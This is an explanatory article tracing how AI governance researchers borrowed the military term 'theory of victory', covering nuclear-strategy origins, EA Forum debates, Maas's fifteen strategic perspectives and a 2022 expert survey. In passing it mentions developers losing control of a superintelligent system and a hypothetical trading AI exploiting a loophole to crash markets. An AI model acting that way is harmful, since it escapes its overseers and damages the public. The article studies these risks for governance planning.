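# How AI governance researchers adopted the military term "theory of victory"

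## What a theory of victory means in military strategy

In military strategy, a theory of victory is an account of what winning a conflict would mean and how a side's actions would bring that about. American strategists argued over the phrase during the nuclear debates of the late 1970s, and it came into somewhat wider use among defence planners and in the US war colleges after 2015. Since about 2022, researchers and funders concerned with extreme risks from artificial intelligence have borrowed it for accounts of how humanity could safely get through the arrival of very powerful AI systems. Military strategists did not fully agree on what the phrase covers or whether it adds anything to the word "strategy".

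### From Gray to Roberts

The nuclear strategist Colin Gray, in *Nuclear Strategy* (1979), asked what an American president would do if deterrence failed. American policy was built around assured destruction, the threat to answer a nuclear attack by devastating the attacker's country. Once that threat had failed, the president could surrender or carry on without a clear strategy. Roberts (2020), in *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue*, quotes Gray's central complaint that the United States and its European allies had no picture of a favourable end to the war or of the balance of power after it. Gray argued that a government needed such a picture before it could decide how to use its nuclear weapons or which forces to keep. Talk of winning a nuclear war also offended many people, and Roberts describes a near taboo on it that has lasted ever since.

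Bartholomees (2008), a professor of military history at the US Army War College, argued in *Theory of Victory* that theorists had written a great deal about how to win wars but very little about what winning is. He defined victory as someone's assessment of the situation after a war, not something that can be measured by casualties or captured ground alone. He divided this assessment into achievement, which is how well a side carried out its strategy, and decisiveness, which is how far the outcome settled the political dispute behind the war. The First World War looked like an Allied victory in 1918. Later observers still considered it a military success, but thought it had left the underlying issues unresolved and made some of them worse. For Bartholomees, a strategic victory must rate well on both achievement and decisiveness, last, and be acknowledged by the loser.

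On this view, battles matter only for their political results. Bartholomees retells an exchange from after the Vietnam War, in which Colonel Harry Summers told a North Vietnamese officer that the Americans had won all the battles. The officer replied, "That may be so, but it is also irrelevant."

Bartholomees wanted a general theory of victory that would apply to any war. He noted that Bradford Lee, at the Naval War College, used the term more narrowly, for a theory of how to win a specific contest against a specific enemy. Roberts, who directed a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, used it in Lee's sense, as do AI governance researchers.

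Roberts first combined the dictionary definitions of "theory" and "victory" into a plausible set of principles for overcoming an enemy, but found this too loose. War colleges teach strategy as the alignment of ends (the outcomes a government wants), ways (courses of action) and means (the tools for carrying them out). A planner can align all three without explaining why the actions should produce the outcome. Roberts reserves "theory of victory" for that explanation. He takes his wording from Hoffman's *The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy* (2020), which calls it a "continuous thread of thinking". If the explanation stays implicit, nobody can test it, and on inspection it may turn out to be a slogan such as "peace through strength", or wishful thinking about how the enemy will behave.

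Some defence planners objected that the term is redundant because any strategy already contains such a theory. Roberts agrees that the theory belongs inside the strategy, but says planners often leave it unstated. He wants it made explicit so that it can be tested in wargames and exercises and challenged by critics from outside the military.

### End state, causal claim and opponent

In military strategy, a theory of victory has three parts: an end state that would count as success, an opponent whose choices have to change, and a causal claim that links actions to the end state. *Denial Is the Worst Except for All the Others* (Heim, Burdette and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024) describes all three for a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. In its deliberately narrow end state, Taiwan keeps its de facto independence, perhaps without a formal settlement, and the United States gives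 up the idea of punishing China. The opponent is the leadership in Beijing, which must decide to stop while it still has the forces to go on, because a nuclear power that has lost its conventional army can still annihilate the winner. The causal claim, which the paper calls denial, is that destroying the ships and aircraft carrying the invasion would convince Beijing that it cannot take the island, even with more fighting.

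The causal claim can change while the end state and the opponent stay the same. In what Heim and colleagues call military cost imposition, the United States would blockade Chinese trade or bomb valuable targets until the damage outweighed what Taiwan was worth to Beijing. They think this theory is likely to fail at the choice of targets, which must be valuable enough to change Beijing's mind but not so valuable that hitting them sets off a dangerous escalation. American planners met the same problem in 1980, when the joint staff proposed to deter or answer a Soviet seizure of Iran by striking Soviet targets unconnected with the invasion. A senior Pentagon official asked "what escalation and where" would achieve this, and the joint staff could find nothing that would hurt Moscow enough without risking a worldwide war.

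The Modern War Institute's *Channeling the Legacy of Kennan* states the causal claim in one sentence: if we do X, the target will react with Y because of Z, and Y will move conditions towards the end state. In its example, the United States sails a carrier group through the Taiwan Strait after Chinese aircraft have entered Taiwan's air defence zone, assuming that Beijing will recognise American resolve. Writing the plan out this way shows that it depends on a guess about how Chinese leaders will interpret the move.

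Why the opponent's choices matter so much is clearest in a formula that Bartholomees takes from Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war:

R = M × W

R, the enemy's power of resistance, is the product of M, the total means at its disposal, and W, the strength of its will. Victory comes as R approaches zero. Driving either factor to zero would be enough, but Bartholomees doubts that M ever reaches zero, since one soldier with a knife may always be willing to fight on. Destroying the enemy's means without breaking its will only weakens it. He concludes that victory in war is about breaking will, and that armies attack other armies largely to persuade someone to quit. In a limited war, breaking the government's will may be enough, while in a counterinsurgency the population's will matters most.

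### Afghanistan: a campaign without an ending

Hoffman uses the American war in Afghanistan as an example of military success with no theory behind it. The campaign under way in 2002 efficiently drove the Taliban from power. Of that campaign and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Hoffman asks General David Petraeus's question, "Tell me how this ends?" The United States hoped for a stable and politically viable Afghanistan, but Hoffman finds it hard to say when, if ever, it had a coherent account of how beating the Taliban would produce one. In 2009 the American commander, General Stanley McChrystal, used the phrase "strategy of success" several times in his assessment of the war. The war was still going on when Hoffman wrote, by then the longest in American history, and the Taliban retook Kabul the following year.

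He says only that the United States "arguably" had a narrow theory of military victory, and he leaves open whether that theory was too narrow from the start or whether conditions changed and called for a new political aim. His model of a clear theory is containment, the Cold War strategy based on the diplomat George Kennan's judgement that the Soviet Union would decay from within. Kennan's causal claim looks more solid in hindsight because the Soviet Union did collapse.

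### AI governance and its planning terms

AI governance covers the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI. It also covers research into what these should be. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts that research into work that clarifies the problems, work that identifies who could act on them and by what means, and work that recommends what to do. The field's vocabulary is far from settled. Another review from the institute, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, collects 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI systems alone.

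Almost any discussion of victory over AI risk uses two terms. Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would be at least as large as those of the industrial revolution, regardless of how it works internally. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, for example under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove. A disaster that killed millions of people would not meet the definition if the survivors could fully recover.

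People who run or fund projects often plan with a theory of change, which sets out the steps by which a project should achieve what its backers want. For example, a small institute that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities might plan to publish its results so that regulators read them and make developers fix the faults before release, and fewer dangerous systems reach the public. This reasoning runs forward from the institute's own work. Every step could succeed and the overall danger could still be high, because the plan doesn't cover a developer in another country. A theory of victory starts from a world in which the danger has passed and works back to what would have to happen to get there, whoever does it. Planners may then find a necessary task that no project has taken on, which they could easily miss if they started from a single institute. The distinction is not always this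 clear, because *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* treats theories of change as something a whole field can have, and one that broad comes close to a theory of victory.

### War without an enemy

When the term moves from war to AI risk, the most obvious change is in the opponent. Some of the dangers involve an enemy, such as a terrorist group that uses AI to build a weapon, but others need not. Convergence Analysis, an AI risk research organisation, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which threaten humanity's survival only if someone decides to use them. The developers of a superintelligent AI system could lose control of it without anyone intending harm. Preventing that means changing the choices of companies and governments, many of which would themselves like to avoid the disaster. An AI system that had escaped human control might count as an opponent, but it would not yet exist when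 the planners made their plans.

Strategists do not always consider "victory" the right word. Hoffman prefers "theory of success" for national strategy, arguing that such strategy rarely aims to defeat an adversary. Roberts accepts that term for grand strategy but keeps "victory" for militarised conflicts that the other side treats as zero-sum, where one side's gain is the other's loss. However, a contributor to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, reports hearing that "theory of success" has become a meaningless buzzword among planners.

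Both sides know that a war is over when governments sign treaties and armies lay down their arms. Bartholomees saw that wars against terrorist groups are harder to end this way, because states have no recognised procedure for accepting the surrender of a non-state enemy. With AI risk, there may be nobody to surrender, so planners have to define the end by the condition of the world. They can define it as the close of an acute risk period, in which someone could build a catastrophic system and nothing reliably prevents it, or as existential security, in which the risk has become negligible.

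Military planners can also check a causal claim against earlier wars. Heim and colleagues cite Argentina's decision to stop fighting once it saw it could not hold the Falkland Islands as evidence for denial. The Kosovo campaign of 1999 took 78 days against a far weaker country, so they doubt that bombing works quickly. No society has been through a transition to transformative AI, so people planning for one have to reason from analogies such as the early years of nuclear weapons.

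## How the phrase entered AI governance, 2021 to 2022

People who worry about AI risk began using the phrase in public on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the best ways of doing good. The earliest use found there is about farmed animal welfare. A forum user saw plenty of work in the field but no clear path from it to victory, and asked what theory of victory people were relying on. An anonymous animal advocate asked the question again in February 2024 in *What's your theory of victory for animal liberation?* (cato, 2024) and placed the original two years earlier, which suggests late 2021 or early 2022.

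The original post offered two possible meanings of victory: the complete end of factory farming, or enough success that nearly all the effective altruists working on farm animals would willingly leave for other problems. It then gave four toy scenarios, each with an assumption about when transformative AI would arrive. In three of them, it arrives slowly or never, and factory farming dies out because meat substitutes get cheaper, meat gets more expensive, or people come to care more about animals. In the fourth, it arrives sooner, and the people who build and govern it care enough about animals that no plan for the future includes large-scale animal suffering. The last step of that scenario, "Magic happens, animals don't suffer," is a joke in place of a causal claim.

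One respondent sorted animal advocates' existing plans and listed ways each might fail. Welfare reforms, for instance, might only move production into some equally cruel system. Another doubted that advocates needed a theory of victory at all. If campaigns to make companies treat animals better are highly cost-effective and other progress is hard, advocates can keep running them without knowing how factory farming will end. This argument is reasonable for farm animals, since every hen out of a cage is a gain even if factory farming never stops, but it is weaker for a single catastrophe, where a half-built safeguard may be worth nothing.

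### Six stories of success

On 28 June 2022 Hobbhahn, Räuker, Mühlhäuser and colleagues published *What success looks like*, a set of stories in which the arrival of transformative AI goes well. They called these success stories, not theories of victory, but had much the same aim. They modelled the post on *What Failure Looks Like*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. They also quoted Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on AI risk. Karnofsky saw a lack of well-thought-out visions of a realistic best case. He thought it would easily be worth billions of dollars if AI companies and governments came to endorse one.

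The six stories differ mainly in what happens to the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. In two, the problem never causes serious trouble, because it is easy to solve or because the first transformative system happens to be safe. In three others, alignment is hard and many actors solve it together. In the last, one country gets far enough ahead to avoid rushing.

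| Story | How the danger passes | Causes of success the authors single out |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | A simple method works most of the time, and engineers can see why when it fails | Fast technical progress |
| Many safeguards at once | Models sometimes fool one test but never all of them | Benchmarks, warning thresholds, auditors, red teams, contingency plans, whistleblower protection and others |
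| Accident and regulation | A disaster leads governments to slow AI down, which gives researchers time | Lobbying, publicity, building up the research field, auditors, red teams, benchmarks |
| Alignment by chance | The first system follows its operators' intentions, and they use it to make later ones safe | Treaties, domestic laws, steering research towards safer kinds of AI |
| US–Chinese cooperation | The great powers restrict development until joint projects build aligned systems | Treaties, control of computing hardware, diplomacy |
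| A national "Apollo project" | The leading state pays rivals to stop by sharing technology and political gains | Diplomacy, security clearances, red teams, domestic laws |

The accident story has the most detailed chain of events. An AI system at a trading firm finds a loophole and sets off a stock market crash, and hundreds of millions of people lose their jobs in the recession that follows. Safety advocates use the public anger to win strict rules on advanced systems. The rules slow development, alignment research attracts more money and talent, and researchers use the extra time to find better solutions. The authors had in mind nuclear power, which governments regulated heavily after several accidents. They considered this story somewhat unlikely, but more likely than the stories about easy alignment or many safeguards.

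A commenter argued that an accident might not lead to extra research time. Other countries might blame the state responsible and fix only the particular weakness the accident had exposed. New rules would probably cover the use of AI in the affected industry and leave companies free to keep building larger models.

Hobbhahn and colleagues sorted the causes of success into governance, technical and societal ones, and listed ten variables that affect several stories at once. These include when transformative AI arrives, the number of developers and the "alignment tax", the extra cost of building an aligned system rather than an unaligned one. A small tax makes voluntary safety more likely, because most developers care a little about alignment but much more about profit. Red teams, groups who attack a system to find its faults, appear in three of the six stories, more often than any other cause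 in the table. A funder who cannot tell which story will come true has some reason to start with measures that appear in several, although Hobbhahn and colleagues did not rank them.

The weakest part of the stories is the end state. One commenter noted that even if alignment is easy, it does not settle whose goals the AI serves. Bad actors might build the first aligned system, or well-meaning people might build it and have no idea what to do with it. The authors accepted the criticism and said they had left such problems out to keep the post short. Another commenter asked whether any of the outcomes was stable enough for the field of AI safety to consider its work finished. An author replied that he expected a mixture of approaches that never felt fully stable, something like nuclear weapons today "but on steroids", with norms that most countries follow but a system that a small shock could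 still blow up. He could see no realistic scenario that felt more stable. On this view, most of the stories end with humanity having avoided disaster so far but still in danger.

### Maas's strategic perspectives

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance and international law, made the theory of victory a standard part of describing a strategy. His *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (2022) announced a series of posts comparing fifteen approaches to the field. His introduction had probably appeared by 2 July 2022, the date of a forum post that links to it.

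Maas thought people in AI governance disagreed about what to do partly because they had never laid out their assumptions. He separated three things the field might want. Strategic clarity means having a well-grounded model of the problem and a roadmap that follows from it. Strategic consensus means nearly everyone shares the same roadmap. Strategic coherence means only that different groups do not wreck each other's work. He suggested that a field could do well with several clear roadmaps and no consensus, as long as it had coherence, but that it needed at least one clear account of the world before it could act.

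He called each approach a strategic perspective, meaning a cluster of views that tend to go together. It includes assumptions about the technology and the politics, "a loose theory of victory or impact story", some historical analogies, and a set of goals and actions. The theory could be loose because he did not ask for the full causal chain that Roberts wanted from military planners.

Three of the fifteen perspectives are about regulation. Anticipatory thinkers want policies written now for future transformative AI, Path-setting thinkers want rules for today's AI that set good precedents, and Adaptation-enabling thinkers want institutions that can change later. Two others rely on engineers. In Prosaic Engineering, they improve alignment tools on existing systems and spread them. In Pivotal Engineering, they prepare to align the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly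 the full range of human abilities) in a single attempt, and then to remove the threat from unsafe systems through a "pivotal act". Partisan thinkers back one developer in the race, Coalitional thinkers want a joint programme, and Containing thinkers want transformative AI delayed or never built.

The remaining perspectives are less direct. Network-building prepares a community of experts to advise decision-makers at the crucial moment, Environment-shaping improves institutions and norms in general, and System-changing is based on the view that any good outcome first requires fundamental social change. Exploratory thinkers do research because they consider it too early to act. Skeptical ones wait and see, and Prioritarian ones would work on other existential risks first. Maas left the fifteenth, "Perspective X", blank for anything he had not thought of. Most of his one-line summaries describe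 something to do now, and few describe a world in which the danger has passed.

He planned to take each perspective through six headings, but the series stopped after its second post, before he reached them. The story of US–Chinese cooperation in *What success looks like* is close to his Coalitional perspective, and it supplies enough material to show what a full entry might have looked like:

- Assumptions: alignment is hard enough to need years of patient work, and the great powers are able to make an agreement and keep it.
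- Theory of victory: the powers restrict hasty or secret development and inspect one another until international projects build AI systems that are robustly aligned with human values.
- Internal tensions: an international fund could hold shares in the main AI companies, so that every member gains from a safe transition. Hobbhahn and colleagues, who suggest this, warn that governments with money at stake may lose interest in costly safety rules.
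- Historical analogies: the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and the Treaty on Open Skies lets countries gather information about each other's forces. A counter-example is North Korea, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons anyway.
- Recommended actions: control over advanced computing hardware is an intermediate goal. Informal talks between experts and officials from rival countries could start sooner.
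- Suitability: the plan would relieve the pressure to race, but it fails if one capable country stays outside and the others cannot stop it.

This layout shows that the theory of victory depends on the assumption that the great powers will cooperate. The rest of the entry is useless to someone who thinks they never will, however good the inspections might be.

A commenter on the introduction identified with ten of the perspectives and saw no need to choose between them, since there were many ways to make the future go better and people should do more or less all of them. Maas agreed that the perspectives could be combined, and said he preferred a mixed portfolio while so much remained uncertain. However, some of the actions conflict. Anticipatory thinkers would talk openly to policymakers about AGI, while some versions of Path-setting, Network-building and Pivotal Engineering would avoid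 this. Backing one developer could also make it harder to bring its rivals into a coalition.

Maas then said he would switch to Anticipatory and Pivotal Engineering if transformative AI were very close and the chances of aligning it were reasonably good, and to Containing if alignment looked extremely unlikely to succeed. He held these views weakly, but they base the choice of strategy on facts that people could in principle find out. Another reader suggested adding to every entry the evidence that should make it seem more or less plausible, and Maas said he would.

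### Cunningham's definition and Muehlhauser's correction

On 14 July 2022 Jack Cunningham, an economics student who was moving into AI policy, posted *What is your theory of victory?* on the forum. He said the concept was new to him and asked for corrections. As he first understood it, a theory of victory described the best 5% of possible futures and what would have to happen to reach them. He recommended working backwards from the goal. He thought a theory of change could work the same way, and that the main difference was that a theory of victory covered only the best cases.

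Cunningham found it easy to write a theory of victory for climate change. In his version, research and regulation bring cheap clean energy, fossil fuel markets collapse, surplus energy runs plants that take carbon out of the air, and warming stays below two degrees. He found AI much harder. He wrote that better batteries are simply good, but that people who worked on AI disagreed about whether almost any action would help or do harm.

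Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that he led Open Philanthropy's work on the subject, made the correction in a forum comment as lukeprog (listed under *All of lukeprog's Comments + Replies*). He said that he used "theory of victory" for outcomes in which "we" succeed, whether those were the top 5% of outcomes or the top 20%. His theory of victory for climate change would therefore cover a larger share of outcomes than his theory for AI, because he thought success with AI was less likely.

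Aiming for the best 5% of futures can be too narrow or too broad, depending on how many futures count as a success. If one possible future in five is a success, the best 5% are only a quarter of the successes, and someone who plans for them alone ignores the other three-quarters, which may be easier to reach. If only one in a hundred is a success, four-fifths of the best 5% are failures, so a planner could reach a future in that group and still fail. Under Muehlhauser's definition, the planner first says what counts as success and then asks how likely it is.

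Cunningham thanked him and changed the definition to the best 5%, 1%, 0.1% "or whatever it takes to achieve victory". He kept a later sentence in which a theory of victory is about outcomes at or above the 95th percentile, so the post contains both meanings. The correction also removed the main difference he had drawn between a theory of victory and a theory of change. The remaining difference was that a theory of victory had to define winning, which people could easily overlook. One commenter offered a theory of victory for software developers in effective altruism, in which the movement becomes known for its unusually good software. Another listed five routes by which learning about alignment could lead to a larger and better research field, but did not say how the world would then become safe. Even cato, writing in 2024, used "theory of victory" in the title but asked for a "theory of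 change" in the text.

### No trace of the military source

None of these writers cites Gray, Roberts or any other military strategist for the phrase. Cunningham comes closest to military thinking when he quotes, as an "old adage", a version of General Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. Muehlhauser gives no sources for the phrase's military origin in his comment on theories of victory, but in a later comment he gives several for the military origin of "defense in depth", the use of several layers of protection so that no single failure is fatal.

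Some people on the forum knew the older use. One user who followed AI strategy mentioned having come across theories of victory in readings for a graduate class on grand strategy. But that does not show how the phrase entered AI governance. It was probably in circulation before July 2022, since Cunningham had evidently picked it up somewhere and Muehlhauser's comment describes how he was already using it. The posts do not show who first used it in the field.

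There is no good evidence that the phrase came from research on nuclear weapons, although that would have been a natural route. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, worked on nuclear risk before it had a large programme on AI, and Michael Aird took part in both. His nuclear writing used other terms for a similar way of planning, in which one fixes a final aim and then looks for nearer goals that serve it. Aird's *Overview of Rethink Priorities' work on risks from nuclear weapons* describes a high-level theory of change with more detailed ones beneath it. According to *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk*, effective altruists were unsure even about their highest-level goals for nuclear risk, let alone the intermediate goals and policies that should follow from them. Aird also drafted a project on those intermediate goals in late 2021, and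 later posted it on the forum under his username as *Research project idea* (MichaelA 2023).

### Theories kept in private

The most direct complaint about missing theories came in another forum question, *Where are the long-termist theories of victory / impact?* Longtermists hold that improving the distant future is among the most important things people can do now. The author had read *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill's book arguing for longtermism, before publication and wrote the question while the book was getting heavy publicity, so it probably dates from about August 2022. The author also asked whether the theories were in private Google Docs and, if so, why nobody shared them.

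The author described the longtermist case as a series of increasingly demanding claims: that the distant future matters, that people can probably affect it, and that they have worked out how to do so and how to know when the effort is failing, so that money and people can move elsewhere. Unlike someone who distributes medicine, someone trying to shape the next thousand years will not see within a career whether the work helped. Since longtermists were asking people to change careers and give money, the author thought they should give reasons that others could check.

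The question listed existing theories of victory, including two links on AI governance that its author thought had a rather near-term focus. The author left MacAskill's book off the list because it argued that people can affect the long run but did not set out a plan for doing so. The author suggested starting with one to three specific measures against pandemics and building out from there.

One respondent argued that the AI governance work already answered much of the question, since longtermists consider AI risk very pressing, and that worries about accountability mattered little compared with the enormous value at stake. The author answered that a plan that cuts existential risk by 0.01% does ten times as much good as one that cuts it by 0.001%. Both plans can appeal to the same stakes, so a donor choosing between them has to know how each is supposed to work, which a theory of victory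 would explain.

Nobody in the exchange produced a private document. The person who replied also wanted to see some, but had come across only whiteboard drawings at conferences and a few written ideas. Other writers had withheld scenarios for political or reputational reasons. The person who asked about farm animals had drafted a scenario in which China dominates the world, took it down on request, and asked others not to speculate about it in public. Hobbhahn and colleagues considered adding a seventh story, apparently one involving a pivotal act, but left it out for fear of damaging the reputation of effective altruism. A commenter found this tragic, since a pivotal act could take many forms and people had discussed so few of them. These cases do not show that anyone had a finished theory of victory that they kept private.

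In October and November 2022, Aird surveyed specialists with Max Räuker, who co-wrote *What success looks like*. Their *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, signed MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) on the forum, included a question about each respondent's theory of victory for AI risk.

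## Funders and the 2022 survey of AI governance experts

Open Philanthropy commissioned Aird and Räuker's survey after several years of trouble deciding which AI governance work to pay for. The foundation wanted the arrival of transformative AI to go well, but it had no reliable list of intermediate goals to pursue, because experienced people disagreed about whether many of them would help or do harm. Differing theories of victory could explain some of that disagreement, since the value of an intermediate goal often depends on how one expects the danger to end.

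### Why it was hard to choose what to fund

In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser began with a success from nuclear policy. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the danger that its weapons would spread. Senator Sam Nunn said the task force's report had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators. Later that year, Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar introduced a law to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their arsenals, and by 2013 the programme had disposed of more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser offered this only as an example of how much good technology governance can do. It also shows an advantage that those foundations had over his own, since few people needed persuading that nuclear warheads should be secured.

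With AI, Muehlhauser found it hard to name "intermediate goals" that would clearly improve the final outcome. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might prevent a catastrophe, or it might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. Faster AI progress might bring economic growth and calmer politics, or it might leave less time to build safeguards. He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning the foundation did not know whether achieving a goal would help or harm society in the long run.

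Sign uncertainty makes a grant much less attractive. Muehlhauser gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing almost nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit:

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units

Each unit costs $25,000. Suppose instead that the grant has a 30% chance of producing the 100 units and a 10% chance of doing equal harm. The expected benefit is then 30 − 10 = 20 units, and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000. If benefit and harm were equally likely, the grant would have an expected benefit of zero, however large its effects. Muehlhauser wrote that the foundation often decided not to prioritise a goal for this reason.

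The foundation therefore funded research into how AI might develop and which goals would help. It also supported the few goals it trusted, such as better methods for gaining high confidence in how an advanced system will behave. Other grants paid for scholarships and careers advice, or for training and advice for governments and companies. Most of this money went toward producing knowledge and training people who could be useful under many plans. Muehlhauser said the foundation had no concrete list of goals because its views were still changing.

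He was blunter in 2021, when he wrote that the foundation had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants to spend its money as fast as it wanted. Few people shared its longtermist motives, so most of its AI governance grants went to people who did not. A foundation can pay such people to pursue a clear goal, whatever their reasons for wanting it, more easily than it can rely on them to choose the right work for improving the distant future. Clearer goals would therefore have let it fund many more people.

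Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field and found very little consensus, even on whether slower AI progress would reduce the risk. One reader was surprised that the work was so hard, since hardly anyone seemed to have tried basic steps such as listing plausible goals. Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of this in private, but had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already sympathise with their conclusions. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gives a similar account in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, which says there were few obvious ways to improve the outcome when the foundation first got involved.

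Open Philanthropy also gave Rethink Priorities a contract worth $612,185, apparently in July 2021, for AI governance research that it thought might inform its grantmaking strategy. Muehlhauser investigated the grant. The short public description does not mention the survey, so it is unclear whether this money paid for it.

### What the survey asked

In October and November 2022, the researchers sent the survey to 229 people they had reason to think knew about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47%) responded. In the March 2023 announcement, MichaelA and MaxRa presented the survey as an attempt to increase strategic clarity and cited Muehlhauser on the lack of it.

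The survey defined a respondent's theory of victory as the "main, high-level" plan they would propose for how humanity could plausibly manage the development and deployment of transformative AI and get good, lasting outcomes. An intermediate goal was more specific and easier to act on than "reduce existential AI accident risk", but less so than a particular intervention. Its examples came from global health and development, where "develop better/cheaper malaria vaccines" would be an intermediate goal and a grant to one vaccine laboratory would be an intervention.

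Respondents gave their theory of victory and said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible intermediate goals, and they could suggest others. They also estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive. The announcement summarises these questions but does not give their full wording.

Under this definition, a theory of victory is a plan, whereas Muehlhauser's forum comment a few months earlier had used the phrase for outcomes in which "we" succeed. A plan is more useful to a funder because it sets out who has to do what. But the definition leaves the end state open, as long as the respondent considers it good and lasting. A respondent could aim only to prevent human extinction, or for a civilisation that flourishes for millions of years.

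A low score on the funding question also does not necessarily mean that the respondent thought the goal harmful. Someone might consider a goal excellent and still feel uneasy about funding it, perhaps because governments were already doing the work or because the available grantees were weak.

### What the respondents proposed

The researchers put their summary of the results in a Google Drive folder. At first, readers had to request access and follow a policy on sharing its contents. Aird approved every request, usually within a day. In July 2023 he opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept the sharing policy. He explained in a comment on MichaelA and MaxRa's post that his sense of the risks and benefits had changed, and that the folder had apparently reached the maximum number of individual users.

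The announcement does not include any results, such as how many respondents favoured each theory of victory, how they rated the 53 goals, or how high they put the risk of catastrophe.

Aird discussed some of the findings in a 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*. He listed five theories of victory that many people seemed to converge on. Some came from the survey and others he knew from elsewhere, but he did not say which were which or how many respondents had proposed each. The list is therefore a guide to what people in the field were considering, but it can't be used to rank the theories.

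Two of the five depend mainly on governments. In one, a set of treaties and international bodies monitors AI development and stops anything unsafe, as the International Atomic Energy Agency and other institutions have helped to do with nuclear weapons. In the other, the United States does most of the enforcing, probably with allies. It could restrict exports of AI chips, limit the publication of new algorithms and use satellites to look for hidden projects. Aird expected monitoring to be harder than for nuclear weapons, which need a particular radioactive material, because AI hardware uses much the same materials as phones and laptops.

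In another theory, the leading AI companies make safety a priority and agree on good practices, which a standards body adopts and governments eventually make compulsory. Aird warned that antitrust law might treat an agreement not to race as collusion.

In the single-company version, one company builds an aligned system just capable enough to end the acute risk period. The company doesn't build a more capable system because that would be more dangerous and perhaps harder to align. People often call this a pivotal act, a term Aird disliked because it suggests one dramatic and aggressive move. The company might use the system for alignment research, or to help negotiate and run an international monitoring regime, in which case this theory becomes a way of carrying out the first one.

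The remaining theory is to muddle through. Governments, companies and other institutions get better at managing risk, use many imperfect safeguards, and take sensible steps each year without following a single plan. This may well happen, but it is the weakest of the five as a theory of victory because it does not explain when or why the danger would end. Aird added that all five would need a great deal of alignment research.

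When the interviewers asked whether the field had a plan, he said it had a portfolio of decent ones. He and his colleagues were not very confident that any single plan was at once feasible, sufficient if carried out, and in need of their help to happen.

Aird also gave one figure from a survey of people working on AI risk that he and a colleague had run, evidently this one. Respondents put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by about 2042. Machine learning researchers in a larger survey had said about 2060, although Aird warned that their forecasts were hard to combine. The date also affects which work has to start early. Aird was less excited about a treaty than about some of the work with companies, because he tentatively thought a treaty was less likely to be a major success. But a treaty takes longer to set up than companies take to change their norms, so work with companies would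 be easier to rush at the end.

### Setting theories of victory against goals

Aird described how a funder might use the two main parts of the survey together, in three layers of planning. The funder first gives each theory of victory a weight, according to how much the field should focus on it. The most likely theory need not get the most weight, because it might succeed without help. The funder then asks which intermediate goals would advance or obstruct each theory, and finally which concrete actions would advance or obstruct each goal.

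Several of Aird's examples help one theory and may damage another:

| Goal or measure | Theories it would help | Theories it might harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to track AI chips and limit their use | US-led enforcement; international regime | None that Aird named |
| US export controls on chips for China | US-led enforcement | International regime, by raising tensions |
| Greater government awareness of AI risk | US-led enforcement | Company-led safety; a single company ending the risk |
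| Removing antitrust obstacles to safety agreements | Company-led safety | None that Aird named |

Even these entries are debatable. Aird thought export controls might instead help an international regime by giving the US government more leverage to bring China into it. Government awareness could harm the company-led theory if officials locked in rules before companies had learned which practices worked.

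The calculation multiplies each theory's weight, w, by the help or harm, h, that the goal would do to it, and adds the results:

value of a goal = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Aird gave illustrative weights of 20% to US-led enforcement and 15% to an international regime. If export controls score +5 for the US-led theory and −4 for the international one, their total value is 0.20 × 5 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.4, so they look worth supporting. Swapping the weights gives 0.15 × 5 − 0.20 × 4 = −0.05, which makes the same measure look slightly harmful. Chip tracking that scores +3 for both theories totals 1.05 either way, so a funder who cannot choose between the theories can still support it.

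This is how the concept could reduce the sign uncertainty that had troubled Muehlhauser. Two advisers who disagree about export controls may agree on what the controls would do and differ only on whether the United States or an international body should enforce safety. Aird did not expect anyone to fill in all the numbers, and he said they would not be very robust if someone did.

A researcher could find where such disagreements lay by grouping the survey's respondents by theory of victory and comparing their feelings about each goal. If supporters of US-led enforcement liked export controls and supporters of an international regime did not, the funder would know that the choice of theory mattered. If opinion was just as divided within each group, the dispute would probably be about something else, such as whether the controls worked. And if everyone liked a goal, the funder could pay for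 it without settling the larger argument. The announcement does not show whether the researchers made this comparison.

### What 107 opinions can show

The comparison would have been statistically weak. Dividing the 107 respondents evenly among five theories would give groups of about 21. At the usual one-in-twenty significance threshold, two groups with the same views would appear to differ on two or three of the 53 goals by chance. The groups would also overlap, because a respondent could reasonably favour both a treaty and company-led safety.

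The researchers invited only people from one intellectual community, which made sense because few others had thought about the question. In the interview, Aird roughly estimated that 100 people worked professionally on AI governance out of concern about existential risk. If that was close, the survey may have reached a large part of the community. It could not show what diplomats, chip manufacturers or Chinese officials thought, although most of the theories depend on some of these groups.

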